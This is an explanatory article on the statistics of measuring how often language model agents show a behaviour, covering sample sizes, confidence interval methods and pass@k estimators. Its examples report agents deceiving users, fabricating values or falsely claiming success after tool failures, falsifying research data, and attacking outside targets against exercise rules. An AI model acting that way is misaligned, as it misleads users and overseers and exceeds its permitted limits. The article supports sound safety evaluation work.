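# Sample size and uncertainty in estimating how often language model agents show a behaviour

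## What a behavioural rate is and why it is uncertain

A language model agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by calling tools to search the web, open files or run code, and chooses each next step based on the results. Safety researchers often measure how frequently an agent does something undesirable, such as deceiving its user, and report the result as a percentage. But an agent that deceives its user on one attempt at a task may not do so on the next. The percentage is therefore an estimate from a sample of attempts, much as a poll is an estimate from a sample of voters, and its precision depends on how many attempts the researchers sampled and how they chose the tasks.

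### The terms, with an example

Suppose a user asks an agent for a bank account balance. The agent calls the account service, which returns a garbled value with a status code that means success. The agent can tell the user that the value is unreadable, or make up a balance. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,024 test items of roughly this kind for *Fabrication After Tool Failure*.

A *scenario* is the fixed task, with its tools and setting. A *run* is one complete attempt by the agent at the scenario (also called a sample, generation or rollout in papers). A run is an *event* if the behaviour of interest occurs in it, which here means the agent misleads the user. The *grader*, which may be a person, a program or another language model, decides whether the behaviour occurred. The *behavioural rate* is the probability that a run is an event, for a stated model, setup and set of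 scenarios.

The measured rate depends on what counts as an event. Sethi and colleagues used a language model as the grader, which chose among four labels: an honest report of the failure, a made-up or garbled value presented as the answer, a value that comes with a warning, and a refusal that blames a nonexistent restriction ("I am not able to access account balances"). They count the unflagged values and the false excuses as dishonest, but not the values with a warning. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran 11 models on 200 tasks with obstacles such as broken tools and missing files. Their rule is fairly lenient, because an agent that fabricates a file still counts as honest if it tells the user, or if the file itself merely hints that its content is synthetic. A stricter grader would find more events in the same runs, so the rate would rise without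 any change in the agent.

A behavioural rate also depends on the setup and the set of scenarios. Sethi and colleagues found 14.10% dishonest responses over the 688 items where the tool was supposed to hold the answer. The rate was 0.0% when the tool openly returned an error and 45.3% when it reported success but had blanked out the value. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used 100 scenarios in which a tool visibly fails before the agent writes its reply. Across six models, 22.8% of replies under the ordinary prompt claimed a success that had not happened. In the first three models tested, the rate reached 85.0% in scenarios where the user forces a choice between answers, but was near zero in those with a neutral request. A larger share of neutral scenarios would therefore have lowered the overall rate. OpenAI states in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that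 it picked tasks likely to elicit dishonesty for its test of false reports in coding work, and that it does not expect the rates to match those in production.

### Why identical inputs give different runs

The most familiar cause is sampling. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random. A setting called the temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the likely tokens. At temperature zero the software always takes the most likely token, so in theory the randomness disappears.

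In practice it does not, because of the way servers run models. Computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. A server processes many users' requests together in batches, and the batch size, which depends on how busy the server is, changes the order of the additions. Occasionally the resulting difference changes which token scores highest. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a post from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports an experiment in which 1,000 identical requests at temperature zero for a text about the physicist Richard Feynman produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". After the company rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected them, all 1,000 texts were identical,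 though they took longer to generate. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Yuan et al., 2025) studies the same kind of divergence across different hardware, software and levels of numerical precision.

People who run their own servers can apply that fix. Most studies rent access to a hosted model, which may itself change. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) kept the coding agent versions and model names constant, but they note that the builds, load and routing behind a hosted model can change at any time.

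The agent's environment also varies. A web page may load in a different state, or a search may return new results. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026), a study of agents that operate websites, notes that two runs over the same tasks can have nearly the same overall success rate and still differ on many individual tasks. Grading can add variation too, and *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* lists the evaluation procedure as a source of variability, along with sampling, hardware and environment.

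Small differences matter more for agents than for a model that answers a single question, because every step builds on the steps before it. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three models in two agent programs on 500 coding tasks, ten times each at two temperature settings, and traced where runs diverged. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens. At the 94th, the model planned to "search for" a piece of code in one run and to "check" the source in the other. It then searched a single file in one run and a whole directory in the other. One run failed because the model inserted its change in the wrong place, while the other solved the task. Scores on a long office task can vary just as widely. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on business software, one model scored 0.80 on an expense claim in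 one run and 0.10 in another.

### One scenario as repeated draws

The simplest useful model leaves out these mechanisms and keeps only their result. For one scenario, it assumes that each run shows the behaviour with probability p, independently of the other runs. p is the share of runs that would show the behaviour in an endless series. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) describes scores in the same way, as a long-run average plus a random part that differs from one answer to the next.

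Score each run 1 if it is an event and 0 if not. The score has mean p and variance p(1 − p). The variances of independent runs add up, so the number of events in n runs has variance np(1 − p). This is the binomial distribution, the same one that governs coin tosses. Dividing the count by n to get a share divides the variance by n², which leaves p(1 − p)/n. The square root of that is the *standard error*, the typical distance between the estimate and its expected value over repetitions of the study:

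standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

Since p is unknown, in practice the observed share replaces it. If 30 of 100 runs show the behaviour, the estimate is 0.30, and the standard error is √(0.30 × 0.70 / 100) = √0.0021 ≈ 0.046, or 4.6 percentage points.

The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many runs. With the same share of events, 400 runs would bring it down to 2.3 points, and halving it again would take 1,600. The product p(1 − p) is largest at p = 0.5, so with 100 runs the standard error is at most 5 points, whatever the rate. But when a behaviour is rare, a much smaller error can still be as large as the rate itself. At a true rate of 1%, for example, 100 runs have a standard error of about 1 point.

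An experimenter can accidentally break two assumptions of the statistical model. The first is that p stays constant, which fails if the provider replaces the hosted language model partway through the experiment. The second is that runs do not influence each other, which fails if an agent finds files left by an earlier run. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka gave every run its own fresh container, partly to prevent this.

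In a study with many scenarios, p also differs from one scenario to the next. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates prediction noise, which comes from different answers to the same question, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Runs of the same scenario tend to resemble each other, so using the total number of runs in the formula above usually underestimates the error when the aim is to estimate a rate for scenarios in general.

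### What a 95% confidence interval means

A *confidence interval* is a range calculated from the estimate and its standard error. The textbook version runs from 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above it. For 30 events in 100 runs, that is 21% to 39%. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this version for language model tests with many questions.

The 95% describes the method. If many teams repeated the study with 100 new runs each and computed an interval in this way, about 95% of their intervals should contain the true rate. The percentage that actually do is the method's *coverage*, and it can be well below 95%. If the true rate is 5% and each study has only 20 runs, about 36% of studies will record no events. The formula then gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 0% to 0%, which excludes the true rate, so coverage is only about 64%. *Don't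 Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues that such formulas suit benchmarks with thousands of examples and fail on small ones. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which lets one treat an average of many scores as normally distributed.) Better formulas exist for small samples.

People often misread these intervals. An interval of 21% to 39% is not enough to conclude that the true rate has a 95% probability of lying in that range, because that probability also depends on which rates were plausible beforehand. If an earlier study of the same system had found a rate of 15% in 10,000 runs, it would be odd to be 95% sure that the true rate was above 21%. Repeat studies have their own sampling error, so on average only about 83% of their estimates, rather than 95%, fall inside the original study's interval. The interval also applies only to the average rate, so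 it does not show how much individual scenarios differ.

The interval measures only sampling variation under one fixed procedure, and perhaps the most serious misreading is to treat it as a measure of everything that could be wrong. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, points out that rewording the prompt or changing the grading model or temperature can shift results enough to reverse a ranking, and that standard intervals leave this out. More data then makes coverage worse, because the interval narrows around the value for one arbitrary choice of prompt and grader.

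### Why temperature zero is no cure

Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove the randomness in how the software draws tokens, then doing one run per scenario and treating the result as exact. The exception is when one wants to study the system at temperature zero. Miller gives an example of what goes wrong otherwise.

Suppose a model answers true-or-false questions with a single token. At temperature 1, the probability of a given outcome is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. The variance between questions is therefore 1/12. Randomness within questions adds 1/6 on average, so the total variance of a single answer is 1/4. At temperature 0, every probability above one half becomes 1 and every probability below it becomes 0. This removes the variance within questions but raises the variance between them from 1/12 to 1/4.

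With one run per scenario, temperature zero therefore doesn't reduce the uncertainty. The total variance is 1/4 at both temperatures, so a study of 100 scenarios has a standard error of 5 points. At temperature 1, ten runs per scenario average out most of the randomness within scenarios and reduce the error to 3.2 points. At temperature zero all ten runs are the same, so the error stays at 5 points unless researchers add scenarios. Rounding can also change the rate itself. Miller shows that when the probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, the average rises from 2/3 at temperature 1 to 3/4 at temperature zero.

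The rounding will not be this neat for an agent that writes thousands of tokens, because always choosing the most likely token need not lead to the most likely outcome. Data from Bjarnason and colleagues suggest that the warning still applies to agents. One of their agents solved 31.4% of the coding tasks at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature zero, a large enough difference to treat the two settings as different systems for most purposes. Another showed no clear change (63.5% at temperature 0.2, 63.8% at zero). Repeated runs at temperature zero still gave different results, and for one agent the standard deviation between repetitions rose from 0.7 to 1.2 points.

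Some current models do not let users set the temperature. OpenRouter, which resells access to models, states in its documentation that Claude Sonnet 5 silently ignores any temperature a user passes. A researcher who sets it to zero there still gets ordinary random runs.

### Five claims a study may aim at

The number of runs a study needs depends on the claim the researchers want to make. Five kinds of claim are common, each with its own required sample size, and a study with ample runs for one can be nearly worthless for another.

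1. *The behaviour can occur.* One event that holds up under checking settles this. The UK AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on simulated hacking exercises whose rules ruled out internet access, and in 2 of 500 runs the model still attacked outside targets. Two events are plenty for this claim, though a study of 20 runs would probably have missed them.
2. *The agent usually does the same thing.* This says that most runs of a scenario go one way. A handful of runs can support it if the agent is very consistent, while an agent that splits close to evenly needs many more.
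3. *The rate lies in a given range.* Here the width of the confidence interval decides, and an interval half as wide costs about four times as many runs.
4. *The rate is below a limit.* This is often the claim that matters for severe behaviour, and seeing no events in a small study does little for it. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, or 0.17%. At that rate, 84% of studies with 100 runs would see nothing.
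5. *Two rates differ.* Both estimates carry error, and the size of the gap decides how much error one can afford. On the same research task the older GPT-5.6 Sol falsified data in 36 of 100 runs, so far above 0.17% that 100 runs of the older model were enough. Telling 30% from 33% would take thousands of runs of each model.

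## How many runs to give one scenario

To estimate how often a behaviour occurs, a researcher needs enough runs to make the confidence interval acceptably narrow. For a single scenario, where the runs are independent and share one probability, a short formula gives the number of runs. A study of several scenarios usually needs more. The researcher then chooses how to calculate the interval from the results. The common methods agree almost exactly for 300 events in 1,000 runs, but with 20 runs, or with a rare behaviour, the textbook method can give a very inaccurate interval.

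### The planning formula

The textbook interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the estimate. Call that distance the half-width, d:

d = 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

Squaring both sides and solving for n gives the number of runs:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

Suppose a researcher expects an agent to mislead its user in about half of all runs and wants to know the rate to within 5 points. The formula gives 3.8416 × 0.25 / 0.0025 = 384.16, so the study needs 385 runs. The same calculation for other cases:

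| Expected rate | Half-width | Range aimed at | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | ±10 points | 40% to 60% | 97 |
| 50% | ±5 points | 45% to 55% | 385 |
| 50% | ±3 points | 47% to 53% | 1,068 |
| 50% | ±1 point | 49% to 51% | 9,604 |
| 10% | ±5 points | 5% to 15% | 139 |
| 10% | ±2 points | 8% to 12% | 865 |
| 1% | ±0.5 points | 0.5% to 1.5% | 1,522 |

The formula depends on p, the rate the study is trying to estimate, so the researcher has to guess it. A guess of 50% is safe, because p(1 − p) is largest there, but it can waste a lot of runs. A margin of ±5 points takes 385 runs at a rate of 50% and only 139 at 10%. Thulin (2013), in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, considers the 50% guess needlessly cautious more often than not. Guessing too far from 50% is a worse mistake, because the estimate is then less precise than planned. If a researcher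 plans 139 runs for an expected rate of 10% and then finds 30%, the margin is about ±7.6 points instead of ±5.

A researcher who wants to match the precision of a published result needs to know what its error bars show. According to Arawjo's post *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* (2026), AI companies that plot error bars nearly always draw one standard error to each side, often without a label. These bars have only about 68% coverage, so their length has to be roughly doubled to compare them with the half-widths in the table.

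### What extra precision costs

Narrowing the margin of error from ±10 points to ±5 raises the number of runs needed from 97 to 385, four times as many apart from rounding. At a rate of 50%, the number of events typically misses its expected value by about 5 in 97 runs and by about 10 in 385. The error only doubles because some runs err upwards and others downwards, so chance errors partly cancel. Twice the error spread over four times the runs is half the error in the percentage. Getting from ±5 points to ±1 takes another 9,219 runs.

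A half-width in points also means different things at different rates. Five points either side of 50% is a decent estimate, but five points either side of 1% is nearly useless. Suppose the researcher instead wants a half-width equal to half the rate. Putting d = p/2 into the formula gives

n = 4 × 1.96² × (1 − p) / p

This comes to 16 runs at a rate of 50%, 139 at 10%, 1,522 at 1% and 15,352 at 0.1%. At each of the three lower rates, the expected number of events is 14 or 15, so the relative precision for an uncommon behaviour depends almost entirely on the number of events. A half-width of a tenth of the rate takes about 380 events, or about 38,000 runs at a rate of 1%. Apollo Research ran GPT-6 Astra 10,000 times, and 17 runs contained falsified data, which still leaves a range of about 0.11% to 0.27% for the rate.

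### Four ways to calculate the interval

The normal approximation gives the textbook interval, also called the Wald interval. For 3 events in 10 runs, this interval goes from 1.6% to 58.4%.

Its weakness is that when a study happens to see too few events, both the estimate and the standard error calculated from it are too low, so the interval is too narrow. With 0 or 10 events in 10 runs, the interval has zero width. It can also include impossible values, as when one event in 20 runs gives −4.6% to 14.6%. With 14 or more runs, the lower end is below zero whenever a study sees one, two or three events. Bowyer and colleagues found both faults in results from a real test with 20 questions, in which agents had to spell out strings of letters using 26 tools, one for each letter.

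*The Wilson interval.* Edwin Wilson published this method in 1927. The interval contains every rate that is within 1.96 standard errors of the observed share, where the standard error is calculated from that rate rather than from the observed share. With 3 events in 10 runs, a true rate of 10% would give a standard error of 9.5 points. The observed 30% would be 2.1 standard errors away, so the interval excludes 10%. At 11%, the standard error is 9.9 points and the distance is 1.9 standard errors, so the interval includes 11%.

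There is no need to try rates one by one, because the condition is a quadratic equation in p. With X for the number of events and z for 1.96, its two solutions are

( X + z²/2 ) / ( n + z² ) ± z / ( n + z² ) × √( X(n − X)/n + z²/4 )

For 3 of 10, the midpoint is (3 + 1.92) / (10 + 3.84) = 0.356. The part after the ± sign is 1.96/13.84 × √(2.1 + 0.96) = 0.248, so the interval is 11% to 60%. The same steps give 22% to 40% for 30 of 100, and 27% to 33% for 300 of 1,000. Three events in ten runs are therefore compatible with an agent that misbehaves about once in nine runs and with one that misbehaves in most runs.

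The formula pulls the midpoint away from the observed share towards 50%, roughly as if the study had included two more runs with the behaviour and two more without it. The Agresti–Coull interval is a shortcut that adds those four runs to the data and then applies the textbook formula. Three of 10 becomes 5 of 14, which gives an interval of 10.6% to 60.8%. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, recommend the shortcut for samples above 40 because it is simple.

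The *Clopper–Pearson interval*, from 1934, uses binomial probabilities directly instead of the normal distribution. For 3 events in 10 runs, the lower end is the rate at which the chance of seeing three or more events is 2.5%, and the upper end is the rate at which the chance of seeing three or fewer is 2.5%. The resulting interval is 6.7% to 65.2%. The two ends usually have no simple formula, but standard software computes them immediately.

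The Beta interval is a Bayesian method, so it starts from a prior, which describes how plausible each rate was before the study. The usual choice is a uniform prior, which treats all rates from 0 to 100% as equally plausible. After X events in n runs, the plausibility of a rate p is proportional to p^X × (1 − p)^(n − X). This curve is a Beta distribution with parameters X + 1 and n − X + 1. Cutting off 2.5% of the area under it at each end leaves the 95% interval, which is 10.9% to 61.0% for 3 events in 10 runs.

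If one accepts the prior, the true rate lies inside a 95% Beta interval with 95% probability, an interpretation people wrongly give to confidence intervals. However, the uniform prior is a questionable description of what safety researchers believe, because it gives a rate between 50% and 51% the same weight as one between 0% and 1%, even for a behaviour that everyone expects to be rare.

| Method | 1 of 20 | 3 of 10 | 30 of 100 | 300 of 1,000 |
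|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | −4.6% to 14.6% | 1.6% to 58.4% | 21.0% to 39.0% | 27.2% to 32.8% |
| Wilson | 0.9% to 23.6% | 10.8% to 60.3% | 21.9% to 39.6% | 27.2% to 32.9% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.1% to 24.9% | 6.7% to 65.2% | 21.2% to 40.0% | 27.2% to 32.9% |
| Beta, uniform prior | 1.2% to 23.8% | 10.9% to 61.0% | 21.9% to 39.6% | 27.2% to 32.9% |

In *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026) tested agents that operate simulated phone apps. They propose the Wilson interval for repeated runs of one task in one fixed configuration, because the normal interval shrinks to zero width when an agent succeeds on every run or on none.

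Wilson intervals are lopsided at low rates. The last row of the planning table lists 1,522 runs for a margin of ±0.5 points around a rate of 1%. If the behaviour appears in 15 of those runs, the Wilson interval is 0.6% to 1.6%. The total width is as planned, but more of it lies above the observed share than below.

### How often the intervals contain the true rate

In real studies nobody knows the true rate, so nobody can check whether an interval contains it. Bowyer and colleagues therefore simulated 80,000 studies. They drew 100 true rates uniformly at random between 0 and 1, and for each rate they generated 200 data sets at each of four sizes: 3, 10, 30 and 100 observations. For each data set they calculated intervals at 100 confidence levels, from 80% to 99.5%, and then counted how many intervals contained the true rate. They repeated everything five times with new random numbers, and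 the results barely changed.

Even with 100 observations, the largest sample size, the normal approximation's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The Wilson and Beta intervals came close to the stated level at all sample sizes, and Clopper–Pearson intervals were wider than necessary. The bootstrap, which redraws the observed results at random many times and measures how much the average varies, also did poorly. If a study recorded no events, every redraw will also contain none, so the bootstrap gives no useful interval. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Beta intervals for a single rate.

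The 92.5% coverage is an average over all true rates from 0 to 1, and the shortfall varies widely with the rate. For 100 runs, the exact coverage of the normal interval, calculated from the binomial probabilities, is 94% at a true rate of 50%, 87% at 2% and 63% at 1%. At 1%, nearly all the misses are studies with no events.

One reasonable objection to the simulation is that it draws the true rates from the same uniform distribution that the Beta interval uses as its prior, which guarantees that the interval has the right average coverage. The researchers checked this by drawing the true rates from distributions concentrated around 17%, 50% or 83% instead. The Beta intervals were then too wide in small samples, but this problem faded fairly quickly as the samples grew. Tests with the true rate fixed at 50%, 80% or 95% gave similar results.

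Newer simulations with a different design support the same conclusion. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, used twelve fixed rates between 2% and 98% and samples of 15 to 100. The normal interval's coverage was 69% with 15 observations and 91% with 100, while the Wilson interval's coverage stayed at about 95% throughout. The normal interval did worse here than in the simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, at least partly because more than half of the twelve rates are within 10 points of 0 or 100%. Arawjo also drew small samples from real benchmark results. The normal interval did better on these, with coverage of 85% with 15 observations and 95% with 100, and Wilson's coverage was about 96%. Arawjo recommends the Wilson interval for yes-or-no results.

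### When the textbook formula is enough

Miller recommends the normal approximation, but the examples are larger tests, with between 164 and 9,622 questions. The normal approximation also works for scores with partial credit, and Miller extends it to related questions and to differences between two models. The Wilson formula only handles a count of events among independent runs.

So the two recommendations conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. A study that averages scores over a thousand different tasks can safely follow Miller. For 20 or 100 runs of one scenario, where each run either shows the behaviour or doesn't, the Wilson interval is the better choice and takes one line of code. Bowyer and colleagues agree that normal intervals are usually fine when their assumptions hold. They argue that nobody can say in advance how large a sample those intervals need, and that the alternatives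 do no worse in large samples.

Brown and colleagues show that it is hard to say how many runs are enough for the normal interval to be reliable. At a true rate of 50%, its coverage is 95.1% with 17 runs but 91.9% with 40. Textbooks often say that the method is safe if the expected numbers of events and non-events are both at least 5 or 10. With 40 runs, both are 20, so the study meets this rule despite its lower coverage.

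For rare behaviours, even several hundred runs don't make the normal approximation safe. At a true rate of 0.5%, coverage rises slowly to 94.5% at 591 runs and then falls to 79.2% at 592. The drop is this sudden because events come in whole numbers. In a study with exactly one event, the upper end of the interval is just above 0.5% with 591 runs and just below 0.5% with 592. About 15% of studies have exactly one event, and the additional run makes all of their intervals miss the true rate.

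### When a guarantee matters more than width

The coverage of Wilson intervals is close to 95% on average, but it falls below 95% at particular rates. Thulin calculated the lowest coverage for any true rate between 1% and 99%. It is about 93% with 250 runs and still under 94% with 2,000. The coverage of the Clopper–Pearson interval never falls below 95% at any rate or sample size, which is why people call it exact and why some regulators insist on exact intervals.

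Brown and colleagues nonetheless call the Clopper–Pearson interval "wastefully conservative". Its coverage is often well above 95%, so it is wider than necessary. In Arawjo's simulations, its coverage averaged 98% and its intervals were about a tenth wider than Wilson's. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) describes the drawback of Clopper–Pearson as modest, and the choice among the alternatives to the normal interval as largely a matter of taste. It favours Agresti–Coull, whose coverage never fell below 92.5% in the paper's calculations.

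By Thulin's formulas, the Clopper–Pearson interval's guaranteed coverage makes it wider than the Wilson interval by about 1/n, almost regardless of the rate. In total width, that is one percentage point for 100 runs and a tenth of a point for 1,000. For an interval 5 points wide in total, Clopper–Pearson needs about 40 more runs than a good approximate method. That means roughly 330 instead of 290 if the rate is 5%, and 1,580 instead of 1,540 if it is 50%. The extra runs usually add little to the cost of an agent study. Raising an approximate method's nominal level until its lowest coverage is 95% generally requires more runs for the same width than using Clopper–Pearson.

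People disagree about which interval to use because they disagree about what "95%" should mean. Those who favour approximate intervals want coverage to be right on average over the possible rates, and they point out that it falls furthest below 95% near rates of 0 and 100%, which don't matter in many studies. That defence is weaker in safety research, where the rate of interest is often near zero. Wilson coverage can fall well below 95% at extreme rates, although D'Oro and colleagues write that it stays near the nominal level. Suppose the true rate is 0.17%, the share of Apollo's runs in which Astra falsified data, and a study has 100 runs. A single event puts the lower end of the Wilson interval at 0.18%, just above the true rate. The interval therefore contains the true rate only when the study sees no events, which happens 84% of the time. Clopper–Pearson coverage in the same case is 99%.

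For 1 event in 100 runs, the Wilson interval is 0.18% to 5.4% and the Clopper–Pearson interval is 0.03% to 5.4%. The upper limits are almost the same, so a developer who wants to show that a behaviour is rarer than some limit gains almost nothing from using Clopper–Pearson in a case like this. A critic who wants to claim that the behaviour happens *at least* at some rate should use Clopper–Pearson, because Wilson's lower limit is too high.

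The guarantee also depends on the binomial model. Thulin argues that exact methods make sense for counts because one can often be sure that the data are binomial. That may be true of a coin or a production line, but an agent's rate can change partway through a study, or one run can influence the next. The guarantee of at least 95% coverage then no longer holds for Clopper–Pearson, just as it doesn't for the other methods.

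## What a quick check with a few runs can show, and when to run more

Estimating the rate for one scenario to within 10 percentage points can take 97 runs. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) puts the price of a complex run on a frontier model at $5 to $15, so 100 runs of one scenario would cost $500 to $1,500. Many researchers therefore start with three, five or ten runs per scenario.

### Many scenarios or precise rates

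Suppose a team can do 400 runs, and one scenario in ten provokes the behaviour, in half of its runs. If the team runs 80 randomly chosen scenarios five times each, about eight of them will be ones that provoke the behaviour. Each of these has a 97% chance of showing it at least once in five runs, so the team will probably find nearly all of them. If the team instead runs four randomly chosen scenarios 100 times each, the chance that at least one of them provokes the behaviour is only 34%.

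A few runs per scenario give only a very rough estimate of how often a behaviour occurs. If it occurs in three of five runs, the 95% Wilson interval is 23% to 88%. With 100 runs, the margin of error is at most about 10 percentage points either way. A few runs in each of many scenarios therefore suit a search for situations in which an agent misbehaves, but a claim about how often it misbehaves in a particular situation needs many runs of that situation.

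### What unanimous runs prove

If an agent deceives its user in every run of a small batch, the true rate could still be well below 100%. At a rate of p, all k runs show the behaviour with probability p^k. The one-sided 95% lower bound is the rate at which this probability is exactly 5%:

lower bound = 0.05^(1/k)

| Result | Rate is at least | If no run shows the behaviour, rate is at most |
|---|---|---|
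| 3 runs, all the same | 37% | 63% |
| 5 runs, all the same | 55% | 45% |
| 10 runs, all the same | 74% | 26% |
| 20 runs, all the same | 86% | 14% |

An agent that is honest most of the time could still produce three deceptive runs out of three. Four out of four give a lower bound of 47% on the rate of deception, which is still under half, so five is the smallest number of runs that can support the claim "the agent usually does this". Five honest runs out of five are weak reassurance, since the agent might still deceive its user as much as 45% of the time.

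These bounds assume that the researcher chose the behaviour in advance. If the researcher would have accepted either five deceptive runs or five honest ones as proof of a habit, an agent that deceives in half its runs will wrongly appear to have one in 6.25% of studies. Requiring six matching runs lowers this to 3.1%.

The bounds also apply to one scenario at a time. If the behaviour has a rate of 50% in 20 of a study's 80 scenarios, five runs per scenario will all agree in about one of those 20. In a scenario with a rate of 80%, five runs will all agree a third of the time.

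*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) uses a general inequality to give a looser guarantee for the agreement among repeated runs. After three runs, its margin between the observed share and the true one is 78 percentage points, which is useless, as Mehta acknowledges. The margin is 43 points after ten runs and 30 after 20. For outcomes with only two values, the binomial calculation gives a much tighter bound. After ten unanimous runs, Mehta's inequality puts the rate above 57%, while the two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval starts at 69%.

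### When the majority points the wrong way

Runs of the same scenario often disagree, and it is tempting to take the majority as the agent's usual behaviour. Suppose the agent deceives its user in 60% of runs. A majority of five runs will be honest if there are no more than two deceptive ones, which has probability

0.4⁵ + 5 × 0.6 × 0.4⁴ + 10 × 0.6² × 0.4³ = 0.32

If an agent shows a behaviour in 60% of runs overall, the behaviour will be absent from most runs in 32% of five-run studies, giving a wrong majority. That risk falls to 6% at a true rate of 80%, and to less than 1% at 90%. At a true rate of 60%, it takes about 65 runs to reduce the risk to 5%.

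Five runs can't reliably show whether an agent deceives its user more or less than half the time, but this matters less if nobody needs a label for the scenario. An agent that deceives its user in 40% of runs is about as worrying as one that does so in 60%, and "three of five" describes the data better than "usually deceptive".

### Seeing a behaviour at all

If an agent shows a behaviour with probability p, then k runs all miss it with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of seeing it at least once is

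1 − (1 − p)^k

If an agent shows a behaviour in 10% of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once is 41% with five runs and 65% with ten, so a ten-run check will miss it about a third of the time. Raising the chance to 95% takes 29 runs, or roughly 300 if the rate is 1%.

### pass@k and pass^k

Papers on agents often report this kind of probability as *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. They may also use *pass^k*, the probability that all k attempts succeed. For a scenario with success probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k is p^k. In safety work, a "success" can be any outcome of interest. For example, pass@10 for deception is the chance that the agent deceives in at least one of ten runs, and pass^10 for honesty is the chance that it is honest in all ten.

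Since p is unknown, researchers have to estimate both quantities from data. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, set out the unbiased estimators, meaning those that are right on average over repeated studies. For X successes in n runs, with k no larger than n:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − X, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(X, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, which is zero if b is larger than a. The formulas give the fraction of all possible sets of k runs, chosen from the n, that contain at least one success (pass@k) or only successes (pass^k). For example, if six of ten runs succeed and k = 3, there are 120 possible sets of three runs. Four contain no successes, so pass@3 is 116/120, or 97%. Twenty contain only successes, so pass^3 is 20/120, or 17%.

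A simpler method is to plug the observed success rate into p^k, which gives 0.6³ = 22% in this example, but this overstates consistency on average. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time, so that its true pass^2 is 25%, and a study makes two runs. The observed rate will be 0, 50% or 100%, with probabilities of one quarter, one half and one quarter. Its square will be 0, 25% or 100%, which averages 37.5%. Overestimating the success rate raises the result by more than underestimating it by the same amount lowers it, because the curve p^k gets steeper as p rises. Plugging in the rate is equivalent to drawing k of the observed runs with replacement, so the same successful run can count twice.

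The plug-in estimate can be far off when k is close to n. If the true success rate is 80%, the agent succeeds five times in a row 33% of the time, but the plug-in estimate from five runs averages 48%. The unbiased formula is correct on average, but when k equals n it can only return 0% or 100%, so a usable estimate of pass^5 for one scenario requires many more than five runs.

The estimate for a set of scenarios is the average of the estimates for each scenario. Calculating it from the overall success rate gives a different and usually meaningless number. For example, one coding agent tested by Bjarnason and colleagues solved 34.4% of its tasks on an average attempt. Its pass@5 (the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds) was 52.9%, and its pass^5 (the chance that all five succeed) was 15.5%. Plugging 34.4% into the formulas would have given 88% and 0.5%, because that treats every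 task as equally hard, when the agent solved some tasks nearly every time and others almost never.

The choice of k can also change the conclusion. Milletarì and Kundu compared a model before and after further training, on about 500 tasks in five business settings. Training raised the average success rate in every setting, by 4 to 15 points. At pass@5 the overall difference was no longer statistically clear, and at pass@20 it almost disappeared. The training seems to have made the model succeed more often on tasks it could already solve sometimes. A large k can show whether an agent is able to do something at all, but it hides changes in how often the agent does it.

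Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which rates 15 agents on two benchmarks, had to correct its consistency score because of a small-sample problem. The old score compared the variance between runs with the largest variance possible at the observed success rate. The variance estimate included a standard correction for small samples, which made it too large for this comparison. As a result, every task with mixed results got a negative score, which the software set to zero. The new score is (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the observed success rate, so it is 1 when all runs agree and 0 when they split evenly. This describes the observed runs, as the Princeton team intends. As an estimate of the agent's long-run consistency, it would be too high for the same reason as the plug-in pass^k. With five runs, an agent that succeeds half the time in the long run would score 0.2 on average, although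 its long-run score is 0.

### What repeated runs of agents have shown

Mehta gave four models 200 questions that required searching through several documents, and ran each model ten times on each question, for 8,000 runs in all. The models' average success rates were 81.5%, 79.6%, 73.7% and 72.2%. Mehta then simulated 10,000 ordinary single-run evaluations, each time drawing one of the ten runs at random for every question and model. In 29.3% of these simulations, the ranking of the four models differed from the one based on all runs.

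This figure includes every swap in the ranking, however small the gap between the models. The top two models are less than 2 points apart, as are the bottom two, so most of the errors are probably swaps between models that are nearly equal. Mehta's interval of 28.4% to 30.1% is about as wide as expected from the 10,000 random draws alone. It leaves out uncertainty about the reference ranking, which comes from the same runs, and about how the models would do on other questions.

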